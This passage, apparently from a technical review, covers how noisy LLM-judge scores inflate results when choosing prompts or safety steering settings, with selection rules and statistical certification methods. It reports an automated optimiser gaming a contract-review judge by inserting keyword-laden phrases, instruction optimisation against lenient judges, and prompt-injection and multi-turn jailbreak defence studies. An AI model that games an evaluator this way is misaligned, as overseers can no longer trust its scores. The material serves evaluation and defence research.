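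They compared sets of 16, 64 and 256 selection items, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and set size. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The correct answers were all known, so scoring needed no judge. They also measured each instruction's accuracy on 600 held-out items. They had fixed the hypotheses and design in writing before the runs began.

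| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, in points (16 / 64 / 256 items) | Real gain over the first instruction, in points (16 / 64 / 256 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

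The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the Banking77 runs with 16 items, the reported improvement averaged 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not reliably on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores were also noisy because the model's answers to the same instruction varied between runs, which changed up to 9.8 percent of the marks. When Hu and Tang scored the final instructions three more times and averaged the results, the estimated advantage of 256 items over 16 rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 points, and the result was still unclear.

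To test the selection model, the researchers also scored every rewrite in some runs on the held-out items. They picked winners using part of these items and measured the winners' real lead on the rest. The selection model, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, predicted what share of the lead was real with an average error of 0.06 across nine combinations of model, task and software. It was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, which a bell curve does not allow for. With 16 items, between 1 and 51 percent of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real.

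The greedy rule adds a further bias because it keeps only rewrites that appear to improve accuracy. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard error. It will pass only if luck raises its score by more than that, and Hu and Tang calculate that if it passes, its score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Most rewrites after the first round were harmful. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average exaggeration of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the observed figure was 9.1. The agreement held only on average. For Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, based on four accepted rewrites.

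Hu and Tang also tried three stricter acceptance rules. The first required a statistically significant advantage on the items where the two instructions gave different results. With 16 items, it accepted so few rewrites that it lost 7 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. Under the second, they chose the best rewrite on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. This ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule on average, with a standard error of 1.2. The third combined the measured gain with an estimate, taken from earlier runs, of how much rewrites usually help. It ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above.

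None of these rules beat simple greedy acceptance over whole runs, although the third did better in isolated decisions on fresh items. This is possibly because the greedy rule becomes stricter by itself when the items stay the same. Once it has accepted an instruction with a luckily high score, a new one has to beat that score. The exaggeration per accepted rewrite was smaller in later rounds, about 5 points with 16 items.

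These results concern prompt rewriting on tasks with known answers, where a run could compare up to 80 rewrites on the same items and the errors accumulated. With 16 items, the inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. A single safety sweep over one coefficient should usually inflate the best score less, because it tends to use more than 16 prompts and neighbouring values often produce similar responses. The exceptions are large grids with few prompts, such as the 110 settings that Hundia and colleagues scored on 32 prompts.

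Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a case closer to a single sweep. They scored fixed shortlists of prompts for 11 models on a separate pool of mathematics and law questions. The best score on a shortlist was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of this gap was probably a real advantage, since the reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist. When they instead chose the winner on one part of the pool and scored it on the rest, over several splits, the winners' average score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best score on the full pool. This smaller gap is a better indication of the winner's curse, although it also includes the loss from choosing with fewer questions.

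### A wrong number and a wrong choice

Chance can cause two different losses in a sweep. *Inflation* is the amount by which the winner's score is too good, and regret is the amount by which the winner is truly worse than the best setting in the sweep:

inflation = T_w − P_w

regret = T_w − T_b

In the example with 16 equal settings and 100 prompts, inflation averages 3.1 points, and regret is zero because no better setting was available. Inflation can still lead the team to release a model that doesn't meet its own standard. If the team required a harmful-response rate below 8 percent, the winner would typically pass with a measured rate of 6.9 percent, although every setting has a true rate of 10 percent.

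Smith and Winkler calculated how the two losses change as the options move apart. They considered three options whose true values are separated by equal gaps, with independent errors. Their original figures for the exaggeration were too small because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. In units of the noise per option, the corrected figures include:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Winner's score is too good by | Best option wins |
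|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% (all equal) |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 0.2, the choice is wrong 58 percent of the time, but the chosen option is at most 0.4 worse than the best. Expected regret is therefore below 0.25, while inflation is 0.84. At a gap of 1, wrong choices are rarer but are 1 or 2 units worse than the best, so expected regret rises to between 0.27 and 0.54. At a gap of 3, the best option is almost always chosen, and both regret and inflation are small. Regret is largest at intermediate gaps, where the differences are large enough to matter but too small to measure reliably.

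Hu and Tang observed both patterns in an existing tool, MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches for the one with the best score. They ran it with either 16 or 256 selection items, giving it almost identical sets of 16 instructions each time. On TREC, where the instructions differed considerably in quality, using 16 items exaggerated the gain by 5.5 points and led to instructions that were actually 5.6 points worse than those chosen with 256. On Banking77, where the instructions barely differed, using 16 items exaggerated the gain by 6.6 points, but the chosen instructions were only 1.7 points worse. Each result is an average over five runs.

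The contrast was greater with GEPA, a tool that keeps generating new instructions. On Banking77 with 16 items, the winner's score was 24.6 points too high, while regret was at least 1.8 points. Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy for only about a quarter of the candidates, so they may have missed a better one. About 7 of the 24.6 points came from selection items that happened to be easy rather than from the search, because the starting instruction's score was already too high by that amount.

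The distinction is older than these tools. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned two settings of a simple classifier on artificial data whose true error rates they could calculate. They repeated the choice with 100 different validation sets, which correspond to selection prompts. With 64 examples per set, the chosen values were widely scattered, and with 256 they lay much closer to the best ones. Many of the choices made with 256 examples missed the optimum but lay along a "broad valley" where performance was almost as good, so regret was small. The reported error rate could still be too low. On 13 other benchmark datasets, tuning on data later used for testing made the error rate look better every time, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points.

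Cawley and Talbot also argued that low noise matters most in a score used for choosing, even if the score is somewhat biased. In a safety sweep, a consistent judge that is slightly too strict at every setting can therefore be a better basis for the choice than an unbiased judge whose scores are noisy. The argument does not apply to bias that differs between settings.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often tuning leads to a worse choice in ordinary machine learning. They reanalysed large public collections of tuning runs and compared each run's final winner with the settings that had led earlier. They considered only runs in which tuning had at some point brought a noticeable real improvement. In about 60 percent of these, the final winner was as good as any earlier leader. In about 10 percent, it was worse than the first setting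 tried, even though its validation score was better. These figures do not capture all regret, because a run may also have tried a better setting that never took the lead.

Schneider and colleagues show that an error in the winner's score is necessary for such a loss but does not guarantee one, so a team cannot infer from an inflated score that it chose the wrong setting. New test prompts can correct the winner's reported rate without showing whether another setting was better.

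Even when regret is small in terms of harm, the chosen coefficient can be worse in other ways. In the invented sweep at the start, α = 4 narrowly beat α = 2, but the model refused more harmless requests. If the two coefficients are equally safe, α = 4 led only by chance, and the team accepted the extra refusals without making the model safer.

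## Rules for choosing a setting from noisy scores

A team can avoid some of these losses by deciding in advance how it will use the scores to choose a setting. The common rules differ in how they account for chance and side effects, so they can lead to different settings from the same data.

### Five rules applied to one sweep

In this hypothetical sweep, a team tests six steering coefficients on the same 400 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The team will accept refusals of at most 30 harmless requests (15 percent).

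| Coefficient | Judged harmful, of 400 | Rate | First 200 / last 200 requests | Harmless requests refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 18.0% | 35 / 37 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 10.0% | 21 / 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 28 | 7.0% | 15 / 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 26 | 6.5% | 11 / 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 24 | 6.0% | 12 / 12 | 28 |
| 6 | 14 | 3.5% | 8 / 6 | 84 |

Choosing the setting with the lowest judged rate gives coefficient 6, where the model refuses 42 percent of harmless requests. This rule makes sense only if side effects do not matter.

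With a floor on usefulness, as in the first invented sweep, the rule selects coefficient 5 because it has the lowest rate within the refusal limit. But refusal counts are noisy too, and the safest eligible setting is often just inside the limit. If coefficient 5's true refusal rate were 16 percent, it would still meet the limit nearly two times in five. Requiring a measured refusal rate of at most 12 percent during selection would leave a margin, and would exclude coefficient 5 here.

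The one-standard-error rule selects the mildest setting whose score is within one standard error of the best eligible score. Breiman and colleagues applied it to regression trees in 1984 to get simpler and more stable trees, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022). Coefficient 5 has the best eligible score, a rate of 6 percent with a standard error of 1.2 points, so any rate up to 7.2 percent qualifies, and the rule selects coefficient 3.

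That calculation ignores that every coefficient was tested on the same requests. In an analysis of nuclear resonances, *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found that the original rule chose models with far too few resonances, while a version that accounted for shared data came close to the right number. The equivalent for a sweep is to use the standard error of the difference between two settings, which is roughly the square root of the number of requests on which their verdicts differ. Suppose coefficients 3 and 5 differ on 12 requests. The gap of four responses exceeds √12, or about 3.5, so coefficient 3 no longer qualifies. If coefficients 4 and 5 differ on eight requests, the gap of two is below √8, or about 2.8, so the rule selects coefficient 4.

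The evidence for this rule is mixed. In *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026), taking the simplest model within one paired standard error of the best recovered the true model in 184 of 200 simulated datasets, while taking the best score recovered it in at most 162. But *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) found that with a weak signal the rule often discarded every variable, even the relevant ones. A safety sweep with few prompts carries the same risk. With 30 requests and the same rates, the ordinary standard error would be 4.3 points, and the rule would accept coefficient 2, which has a harmful rate of 10 percent. The rule favors the weaker setting unless the stronger one scores better by more than the cut-off, which suits a team that worries mainly about needless refusals but not one that worries mainly about harm. The cut-off of one standard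 error is also only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that a one-sided 5 percent test corresponds to about 1.6 standard errors.

Shrinking moves each score towards the sweep's mean:

shrunk score = mean + H × (score − mean)

H is the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences, as in the selection model described earlier. If all settings are equally noisy, shrinking the scores does not change their order, so it can affect the choice only when scores tie or are compared with a limit or a cost. Over all six coefficients, H is above 0.95 because the scores of coefficients 1 and 6 are so different from the rest. Shrinking then moves the score of coefficient 5 only from 6.0 to 6.1 percent, and coefficient 5 remains the best eligible setting.

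The result changes if the team pools only coefficients 3, 4 and 5. Their counts have a variance of 4, which is below the roughly 4.7 that chance alone would produce if coefficients 3 and 4 also differ on eight requests. The estimate of H is then zero, all three scores become 6.5 percent, and the team can break the tie in favour of coefficient 3. Three scores are too few to estimate H well. Since the result depends on which settings are pooled, the team should choose them beforehand.

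The last rule is to choose a setting on one half of the requests and confirm it on the other. On the first 200, coefficient 4 has the lowest eligible rate, 5.5 percent. On the last 200, its rate is 7.5 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for coefficient 3. If the team had agreed to use the next milder setting when the winner did not beat it on the second half, it would use coefficient 3. The second half would then have influenced the choice too, so the team would need new test prompts for an unbiased final figure. Splitting also makes each score noisier, and in Hu and Tang's experiments a rule of this kind did not beat greedy choice.

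| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest judged rate | 6 |
| Lowest rate within the refusal limit | 5 |
| Mildest within one standard error, ordinary / paired | 3 / 4 |
| Shrinking, all six pooled / only 3 to 5 pooled | 5 / 3 |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | 4, not confirmed; falls back to 3 |

A team that picked its rule after seeing the scores could justify any coefficient from 3 to 6. The scores clearly show that coefficient 1 is too harmful and coefficient 6 too restrictive, but the harm levels at 3, 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart. Refusals differ more, rising from 8 percent at 3 to 14 percent at 5, so a milder setting is reasonable unless the team would accept six more points of refusals to avoid even one point of harm.

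### SIREN

A team may also want to know how well its whole selection procedure performs. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in their study of prompt shortlists, estimates this with repeated splits:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Score every candidate on a separate pool of test items that played no part in the search.
3. Split the pool at random into a selection half and a held-out half.
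4. Turn each candidate's average score on the selection half into a weight.
5. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
6. Repeat for ten splits and average the results.

The weight of candidate k, with score s_k on the selection half, is

w_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where a smaller τ puts more weight on the best candidate. To measure uncertainty, SIREN calculates how much each test item contributed to the final estimate, both through the held-out scores and through its effect on the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and records how much the estimate varies. This *bootstrap* approximates what would happen with a new pool of items, and it does not require running the search or the models again.

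For a large enough pool, the resulting intervals are guaranteed to contain the frozen shortlist's average performance under this weighting at the stated rate, such as 95 percent. The guarantee does not apply to a new search that might produce a different shortlist. Without further conditions, it also does not apply to the usual practice of always taking the top scorer, because a tiny change in scores can then switch the winner. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, intervals for that practice contained the target only 89.8 percent of the time, while the weighted version stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 percent.

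The choice of τ matters a great deal in a safety sweep. Zhang and colleagues used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, which gives the candidates almost equal weights. For coefficients 1 to 5 in the invented sweep, this setting would give a harmful-response rate of about 9.3 percent, close to the plain average of 9.5. A team would expect that rate if it picked a coefficient almost at random, not if it used coefficient 5. Setting τ = 0.01 would give about 6.4 percent, but noise in the scores would then change the weights much more.

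Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with how its own selection rule performed on fresh data. SIREN's estimates were off by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for reporting the best score. Their pools had more than 1,000 items and their shortlists only six or ten candidates, so the winner's curse was small. A team with one small sweep and enough prompts can more simply score its chosen setting on new test prompts.

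### Testing settings against a limit

Sometimes a team only needs a setting whose harmful-response rate is below a limit L, not the best setting. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a series of statistical tests. For each setting, the team starts by assuming that the true rate is above L and certifies the setting only if the data make that assumption implausible.

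Suppose the limit L is 10 percent, and the team accepts a 10 percent chance, δ, of certifying any setting that exceeds it. For yes-or-no verdicts on n independent prompts, the *p-value* is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of harmful responses if the true rate were exactly L. At coefficient 5, the judge flagged 24 of 400 responses. A setting with a true rate of 10 percent would produce 24 or fewer only about 0.3 percent of the time, which is far below δ, so coefficient 5 passes easily when tested alone.

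Graded scores between 0 and 1 need a more general formula. A simple one, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses, is

p = exp(−2n(L − P)²)

for an average score P below L. With P = 6 percent this gives 0.28, so coefficient 5 would fail. The formula is valid for yes-or-no verdicts too, but it wastes much of the information in them. *Learn then Test* uses a tighter bound that, for such verdicts, is never more than about 2.7 times the exact p-value.

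Testing several settings makes a false pass more likely. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings, so with six the p-value must be at most 1.7 percent. Coefficients 4, 5 and 6 pass, but coefficient 3 fails with 2.4 percent. *Fixed-sequence testing* keeps the full 10 percent threshold for every test. The team sets an order without looking at the data, for example from the strongest coefficient to the mildest, and tests each setting in turn until one fails. Coefficients 6, 5, 4 and 3 then pass, and coefficient 2 fails with 54 percent. The guarantee holds even if harm does not fall steadily as the coefficient rises, but a bad setting early in the order would end testing before the team reached better ones.

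With at least 90 percent probability, every certified setting meets the limit, so the team may choose any of them, even by comparing refusals in the same sweep. The mildest certified setting is coefficient 4 under Bonferroni and 3 under fixed-sequence testing. The guarantee covers refusals only if the team tests those too. Coefficient 5 would fail such a test, because 28 or fewer refusals would occur nearly 40 percent of the time at a true refusal rate of 15 percent.

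Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied this approach to choosing instructions for guard models, which decide whether to block a request or a response. They generated 20 versions of the instructions, used the Bonferroni correction to certify those whose rate of missed attacks was below a limit, and kept the certified version that let through the most harmless traffic. They tested two models on two datasets of prompt injections (hidden or direct instructions meant to hijack a model) at limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In four of the 12 cases, no version was certified. In the other eight, the missed-attack rate on separate test data stayed within the limit.

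A second method rewrote the instructions using restricted feedback from the certification data and found a certified version in all 12 cases. Jawad and colleagues warn that neither guarantee holds if the mix of attacks changes or an attacker can try repeatedly. When attackers had 40 attempts per example, one set of instructions from an ordinary optimiser missed 80 percent of attacks.

### Conformal risk control and value-filtered decoding

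A related method gives a weaker promise but is simpler to apply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, order the thresholds from mild to strict and take the mildest one for which

(harmful responses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ L

The formula, given here for yes-or-no verdicts, adds one imaginary harmful response as a safety margin. It guarantees that the chance of harm on the next prompt is at most L, averaged over all the calibration sets (samples used to set the threshold) that the team might have drawn. The harm rate at a particular threshold can still exceed L. In one of the paper's examples, on medical images with a target error of 10 percent, the error averaged 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits were above 10 percent.

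The method also assumes that a stricter threshold never makes the outcome on any prompt worse. This holds for a filter that, as it gets stricter, only replaces more of the same saved responses with refusals. It can fail for a steering coefficient, because stronger steering may turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and the limit can then be exceeded by a wide margin. One fix is to count a prompt as harmful at a given setting if the response is harmful there or at any stricter setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable methods, whose results change little when the calibration data changes slightly.

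Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding rejects tokens that a probe rates below a cut-off c for safety. They set c using conformal risk control, which they apply to needless interventions rather than to harm. They generate responses to 1,000 held-out prompts without the filter, keep only those that the judge labels safe, and record the probe's lowest estimate at any token in each one. The filter would have altered a response only if that minimum was below c. They then choose the highest c that keeps the number of altered responses within the allowance, which is 42 for 860 safe responses and a 5 percent limit.

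This guarantee holds even for a poor probe, but a poor probe requires a low cut-off that blocks little harm. In the tests, strict limits on needless interventions did little to improve safety. On one dataset, the judge rated 84 percent of responses harmless without filtering and 83 percent with a 5 percent limit on needless interventions. The share rose to about 94 percent only with a 45 percent limit.

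### A guarantee about the judge's verdicts

If a judge labels the calibration data, these guarantees apply to the judge's verdicts, not to actual harm. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of all harmful responses. A setting certified to produce at most 5 percent harmful responses could then produce 10 percent. Calibrating on more prompts would not correct this. A setting whose style hides harm from the judge would also be easier to certify.

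Einbinder and colleagues agreed with their judge on 256 of 280 responses, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. A harmful response that the judge labels safe enters the calibration set as one the filter should leave alone. If 30 of the 860 "safe" responses were harmful and the probe recognised them, they would take up 30 of the 42 permitted interventions, and the team would have to lower the cut-off. Jawad and colleagues avoid this problem because their attack labels come from the datasets. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) avoids it by calibrating a judge's confidence threshold on human labels.

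### Dividing a fixed budget

A larger budget can pay for more settings, more prompts per setting or repeated verdicts on each response. Repeated verdicts are rarely the best use of it. Let v_j be the part of the noise variance per prompt that comes from the judge changing its verdict, and v_r the rest. If a response costs c_r and a verdict costs c_j, the most efficient number of verdicts per response is

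m = √(v_j c_r / (v_r c_j))

In the earlier example, where the judge's changing verdicts caused a third of the variance, v_j is half of v_r. If responses and verdicts cost the same, m is 0.7, so one verdict per response is enough. A second verdict is worthwhile when a response costs more than four times as much as a verdict.

Whether to test more settings or more prompts is less clear. The table divides 2,400 responses between the two in different ways, using Hu and Tang's selection model. It assumes that true rates typically differ from their average by 1 point and that any two settings get different verdicts on 6 percent of prompts.

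| Settings | Prompts per setting | Winner is truly safer than the average setting by | Winner looks too safe by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 6 | 400 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 12 | 200 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 24 | 100 | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 48 | 50 | 0.8 points | 5.1 points |

Going from six settings to 24 brings almost no real gain but quadruples the exaggeration. Trying more settings helps more when they differ more. With a typical difference of 3 points, the real gain would rise from 3.7 points with six settings to 5.1 with 24. Adding values between existing coefficients usually brings less gain than this model predicts, because their true rates tend to lie between those of their neighbours.

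A team can save responses by testing settings in stages. In the six-coefficient sweep, 100 harmful requests per setting and about as many harmless ones would normally be enough to drop coefficients 1 and 6. The remaining 1,800 responses would then give each of the other four a total of 550 requests instead of 400. Zhang and colleagues cite methods for choosing prompts that treat this as *best-arm identification*, the problem of finding the best of several options with a limited number of trials.

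A strict limit requires a minimum number of prompts, however they are divided. To certify any of six settings at 1 percent with the Bonferroni correction and δ = 10 percent, a team needs at least 408 prompts, even if the judge flags no responses. Test prompts and any human labels are additional. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for panels of judges, where each added judge can contribute information but uses part of a limited supply of labels.

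## Testing the choice with a judge not used in selection

The selection judge repeats its mistakes on new test prompts, but a held-out judge may make different ones. If both judges rank the settings in the same order, the choice probably did not depend on errors peculiar to the selection judge.

### Scoring the whole sweep again

The check has four steps:

1. Choose a setting with the selection judge as usual, and record the choice.
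2. Generate responses to fresh test prompts at every setting in the sweep, including the losing ones.
3. Have both judges label all of these responses under the same instructions.
4. Compare the two rankings, and calculate how much worse the chosen setting is than the best one according to the held-out judge.

Testing only the winning setting takes fewer judge calls, but the result is hard to interpret. If the selection judge labels 5 percent of the winner's responses harmful and the held-out judge labels 9 percent harmful, the held-out judge may just be stricter at every setting. Both judges should also get the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its training judge and its reference judges the same prompts, criteria and scoring formula, so that any gap between their scores must come from the judges themselves.

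In this invented example, a team compares five steering coefficients that all meet its limit on refusals of harmless requests. The team chooses one using judge A's labels on 400 selection prompts. Both judges then label the responses to 1,000 test prompts.

| Coefficient | Judge A, selection prompts | Judge A, test prompts | Judge B, test prompts | Judge B's harmful labels, first 500 / last 500 |
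|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 71 / 69 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 51 / 54 |
| 3 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 38 / 42 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 41 / 34 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 44 / 46 |

Coefficient 5 ranks first under judge A on both the selection prompts and the test prompts, so its selection is unlikely to be due to luck on the selection prompts. Under judge B, coefficient 4 ranks first, 3 second and 5 third. The judges agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of coefficients, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. By judge B's scores, the regret from choosing coefficient 5 is its rate minus coefficient 4's, or 9.0 − 7.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

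The gap between the judges' scores on the same responses is 1.0 to 1.5 points at the first four coefficients and 4.0 points at the fifth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this kind of gap while training a model against a judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and the researchers check whether the two score curves move apart. A fixed bias in either judge cannot cause the curves to separate. In the example, the jump at coefficient 5 suggests that either one judge's errors change there or the setting produces borderline responses that the judges treat differently, but it does not show which judge is right.

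The regret of 1.5 points is probably too high, because the winner's curse biases judge B's lowest score downward but doesn't affect the score of coefficient 5, which the team chose on other prompts. If all five coefficients were equally safe and any two received different verdicts on 6 percent of prompts, subtracting the lowest score from coefficient 5's score would still give an average regret of about 0.6 points with 1,000 test prompts and 1.4 points with 200.

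To remove this bias, the team can find judge B's best setting on one half of the test prompts and compare coefficient 5 with it on the other half. Coefficient 3 is best on the first 500 prompts. On the last 500, coefficient 5 has four more harmful labels than coefficient 3, a difference of 0.8 points. With the halves swapped, coefficient 4 is best on the last 500 prompts, and coefficient 5 has three more harmful labels than coefficient 4 on the first 500, a difference of 0.6 points. The average is 0.7 points. This estimate tends to be too low, because the setting that looks best on half of the prompts may not be the best one. On average, the true regret under judge B lies between this estimate and the biased one.

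Coefficient 5 has 15 more harmful labels than coefficient 4, which is only moderate evidence against it. If their verdicts differ on 60 prompts, chance alone typically moves that gap by √60, or about eight. Coefficient 4 is still a sensible replacement, since it is milder and ranks first or second under both judges. But a team that switches to it because of judge B has used judge B for selection, so the 7.5 percent rate is no longer a held-out result. The final figure must then come from new prompts labeled by a third judge or by people.

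### A defence rescored by five other judges

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescored a set of finished defences this way. They trained models to resist attackers who spread a harmful request over several conversation turns. Before each reply, the model writes what the user seems to want, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then improves the decisions.

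The researchers compared two rewards. The self-verified reward uses a simple rule instead of a judge. The researchers know which training conversations they built from harmful requests, so the rule can check whether the model wrote REFUSE in those and COMPLY in the others. The external reward comes from a judge, the HarmBench-13B classifier, which labels the final reply.

GPT-5-mini scored the main results on five sets of attacks totalling 3,738 conversations. Five other judges then scored the same defences. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, averaged over the five sets. The third column shows the best of six competing defences, which the researchers trained on the same data.

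| Judge | Qwen3-8B: self-verified | Qwen3-8B: external | Qwen3-8B: best competitor | Llama-3.1-8B: self-verified | Llama-3.1-8B: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 89.2 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 91.5 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
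| HarmBench-13B | 95.1 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 95.7 |

Five judges and five sets of attacks give 25 comparisons for each model. On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified reward ranked first or second in all 25 and first outright in 22. The external reward fell outside the top two in nine. Ma and colleagues conclude that only the self-verified reward's advantage is independent of the judge.

Most of the evidence suggests that the external reward lost its lead on Qwen3-8B because the lead was small, not because the reward had overfitted to its training judge. It was already weaker than the self-verified reward under GPT-5-mini, and on the hardest attacks, which people had written, it came third under that judge too. Its average lead over the best competitor was only 1.9 points, compared with 7.7 for the self-verified reward, so a modest difference between judges could reverse it, as happened with Qwen3Guard.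 Under every judge, the self-verified reward did better on Qwen3-8B and the external reward did better on Llama-3.1-8B, so the order of the two changed with the base model but not with the judge.

The scores may reflect slight overfitting. Ma and colleagues describe all five additional judges as held out from training, but HarmBench-13B supplied the external reward, so it is not held out for the version trained with that reward. On Qwen3-8B, that version trailed the self-verified one by 2.5 points under HarmBench-13B and by an average of 4.8 under the other five judges. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 2.8 points under HarmBench-13B and by an average of 2.4 under the others. On both models, it therefore compared slightly better with the self-verified version under the judge used to train it. But Llama Guard 3, which was not used in training, gave an even smaller gap on Qwen3-8B, so ordinary differences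 between judges could explain the pattern.

These comparisons are between different methods, not neighbouring values of one setting. Ma and colleagues also varied the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations in the training data, but they used the five additional judges only to score the finished defences. None of the studies described so far used several judges to score a sweep of a safety setting and reported whether the best value differed between judges.

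### Text optimised against a judge

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, also tested transfer between judges, using a system that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score on Swiss law exam questions. In each of six rounds, a model read a judge's criticism of weak answers and revised the instructions. The researchers used 240 questions to choose which version to keep and another 2,541 as the test. They ran the process once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the resulting instructions. The table shows the improvement over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

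| Model answering the questions | Strict judge's score: tuned with strict / lenient judge | Lenient judge's score: tuned with lenient / strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 / 7.2 | 5.5 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 / 12.1 | 6.7 / 5.8 |

Every set of instructions also improved the score under the other judge, so none of the gains came entirely from fitting one judge. The gains transferred better from the lenient judge to the strict one than in the other direction. For three of the four models, tuning with the lenient judge produced a higher score from the strict judge than tuning with the strict judge did, so the judge that gives the final score is not always the best one to tune with.

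Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' written criticism. The strict judge's comments led to narrow rules about particular statutes and types of company, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structuring answers. That explanation would not apply to an ordinary sweep, where the judge supplies only a score. The experiment also used only two judges, which differ in more than strictness, and one random seed, so part of the difference may come from which revisions each search happened to try.

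*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA, the instruction-rewriting tool that Hu and Tang also tested, to improve the citations in an agent's research reports. The agent, the model that rewrote its instructions and the judges all came from OpenAI, so the rewriting might have exploited preferences that OpenAI's models share. When Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic rescored 12 test tasks, the improvement was 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to establish that the gain was larger under Claude, but nothing in these results suggests that it depended on OpenAI's judges.

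Most of the exaggeration in that study came from the selection tasks instead. The winning instructions gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose them and 0.079 on 500 new ones. Memorised answers to training questions made up nearly half of the instructions' text but added almost nothing to the scores, since the gain on those same questions was only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the winner's curse, because the tool had picked the best of seven versions using a noisy judge on a small set of tasks. A check that changed the judge but kept the 24 tasks could have missed much of the exaggeration, which is why the procedure above also requires fresh prompts.

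Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case in which an automated system exploited a judge. The system was improving the instructions of an agent that looked for problems in contracts. One of the judges compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the system made the agent begin every explanation with standard phrases full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems. This is one practitioner's account, based on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, but the separate measure of precision makes it fairly clear that the added keywords caused the rise.

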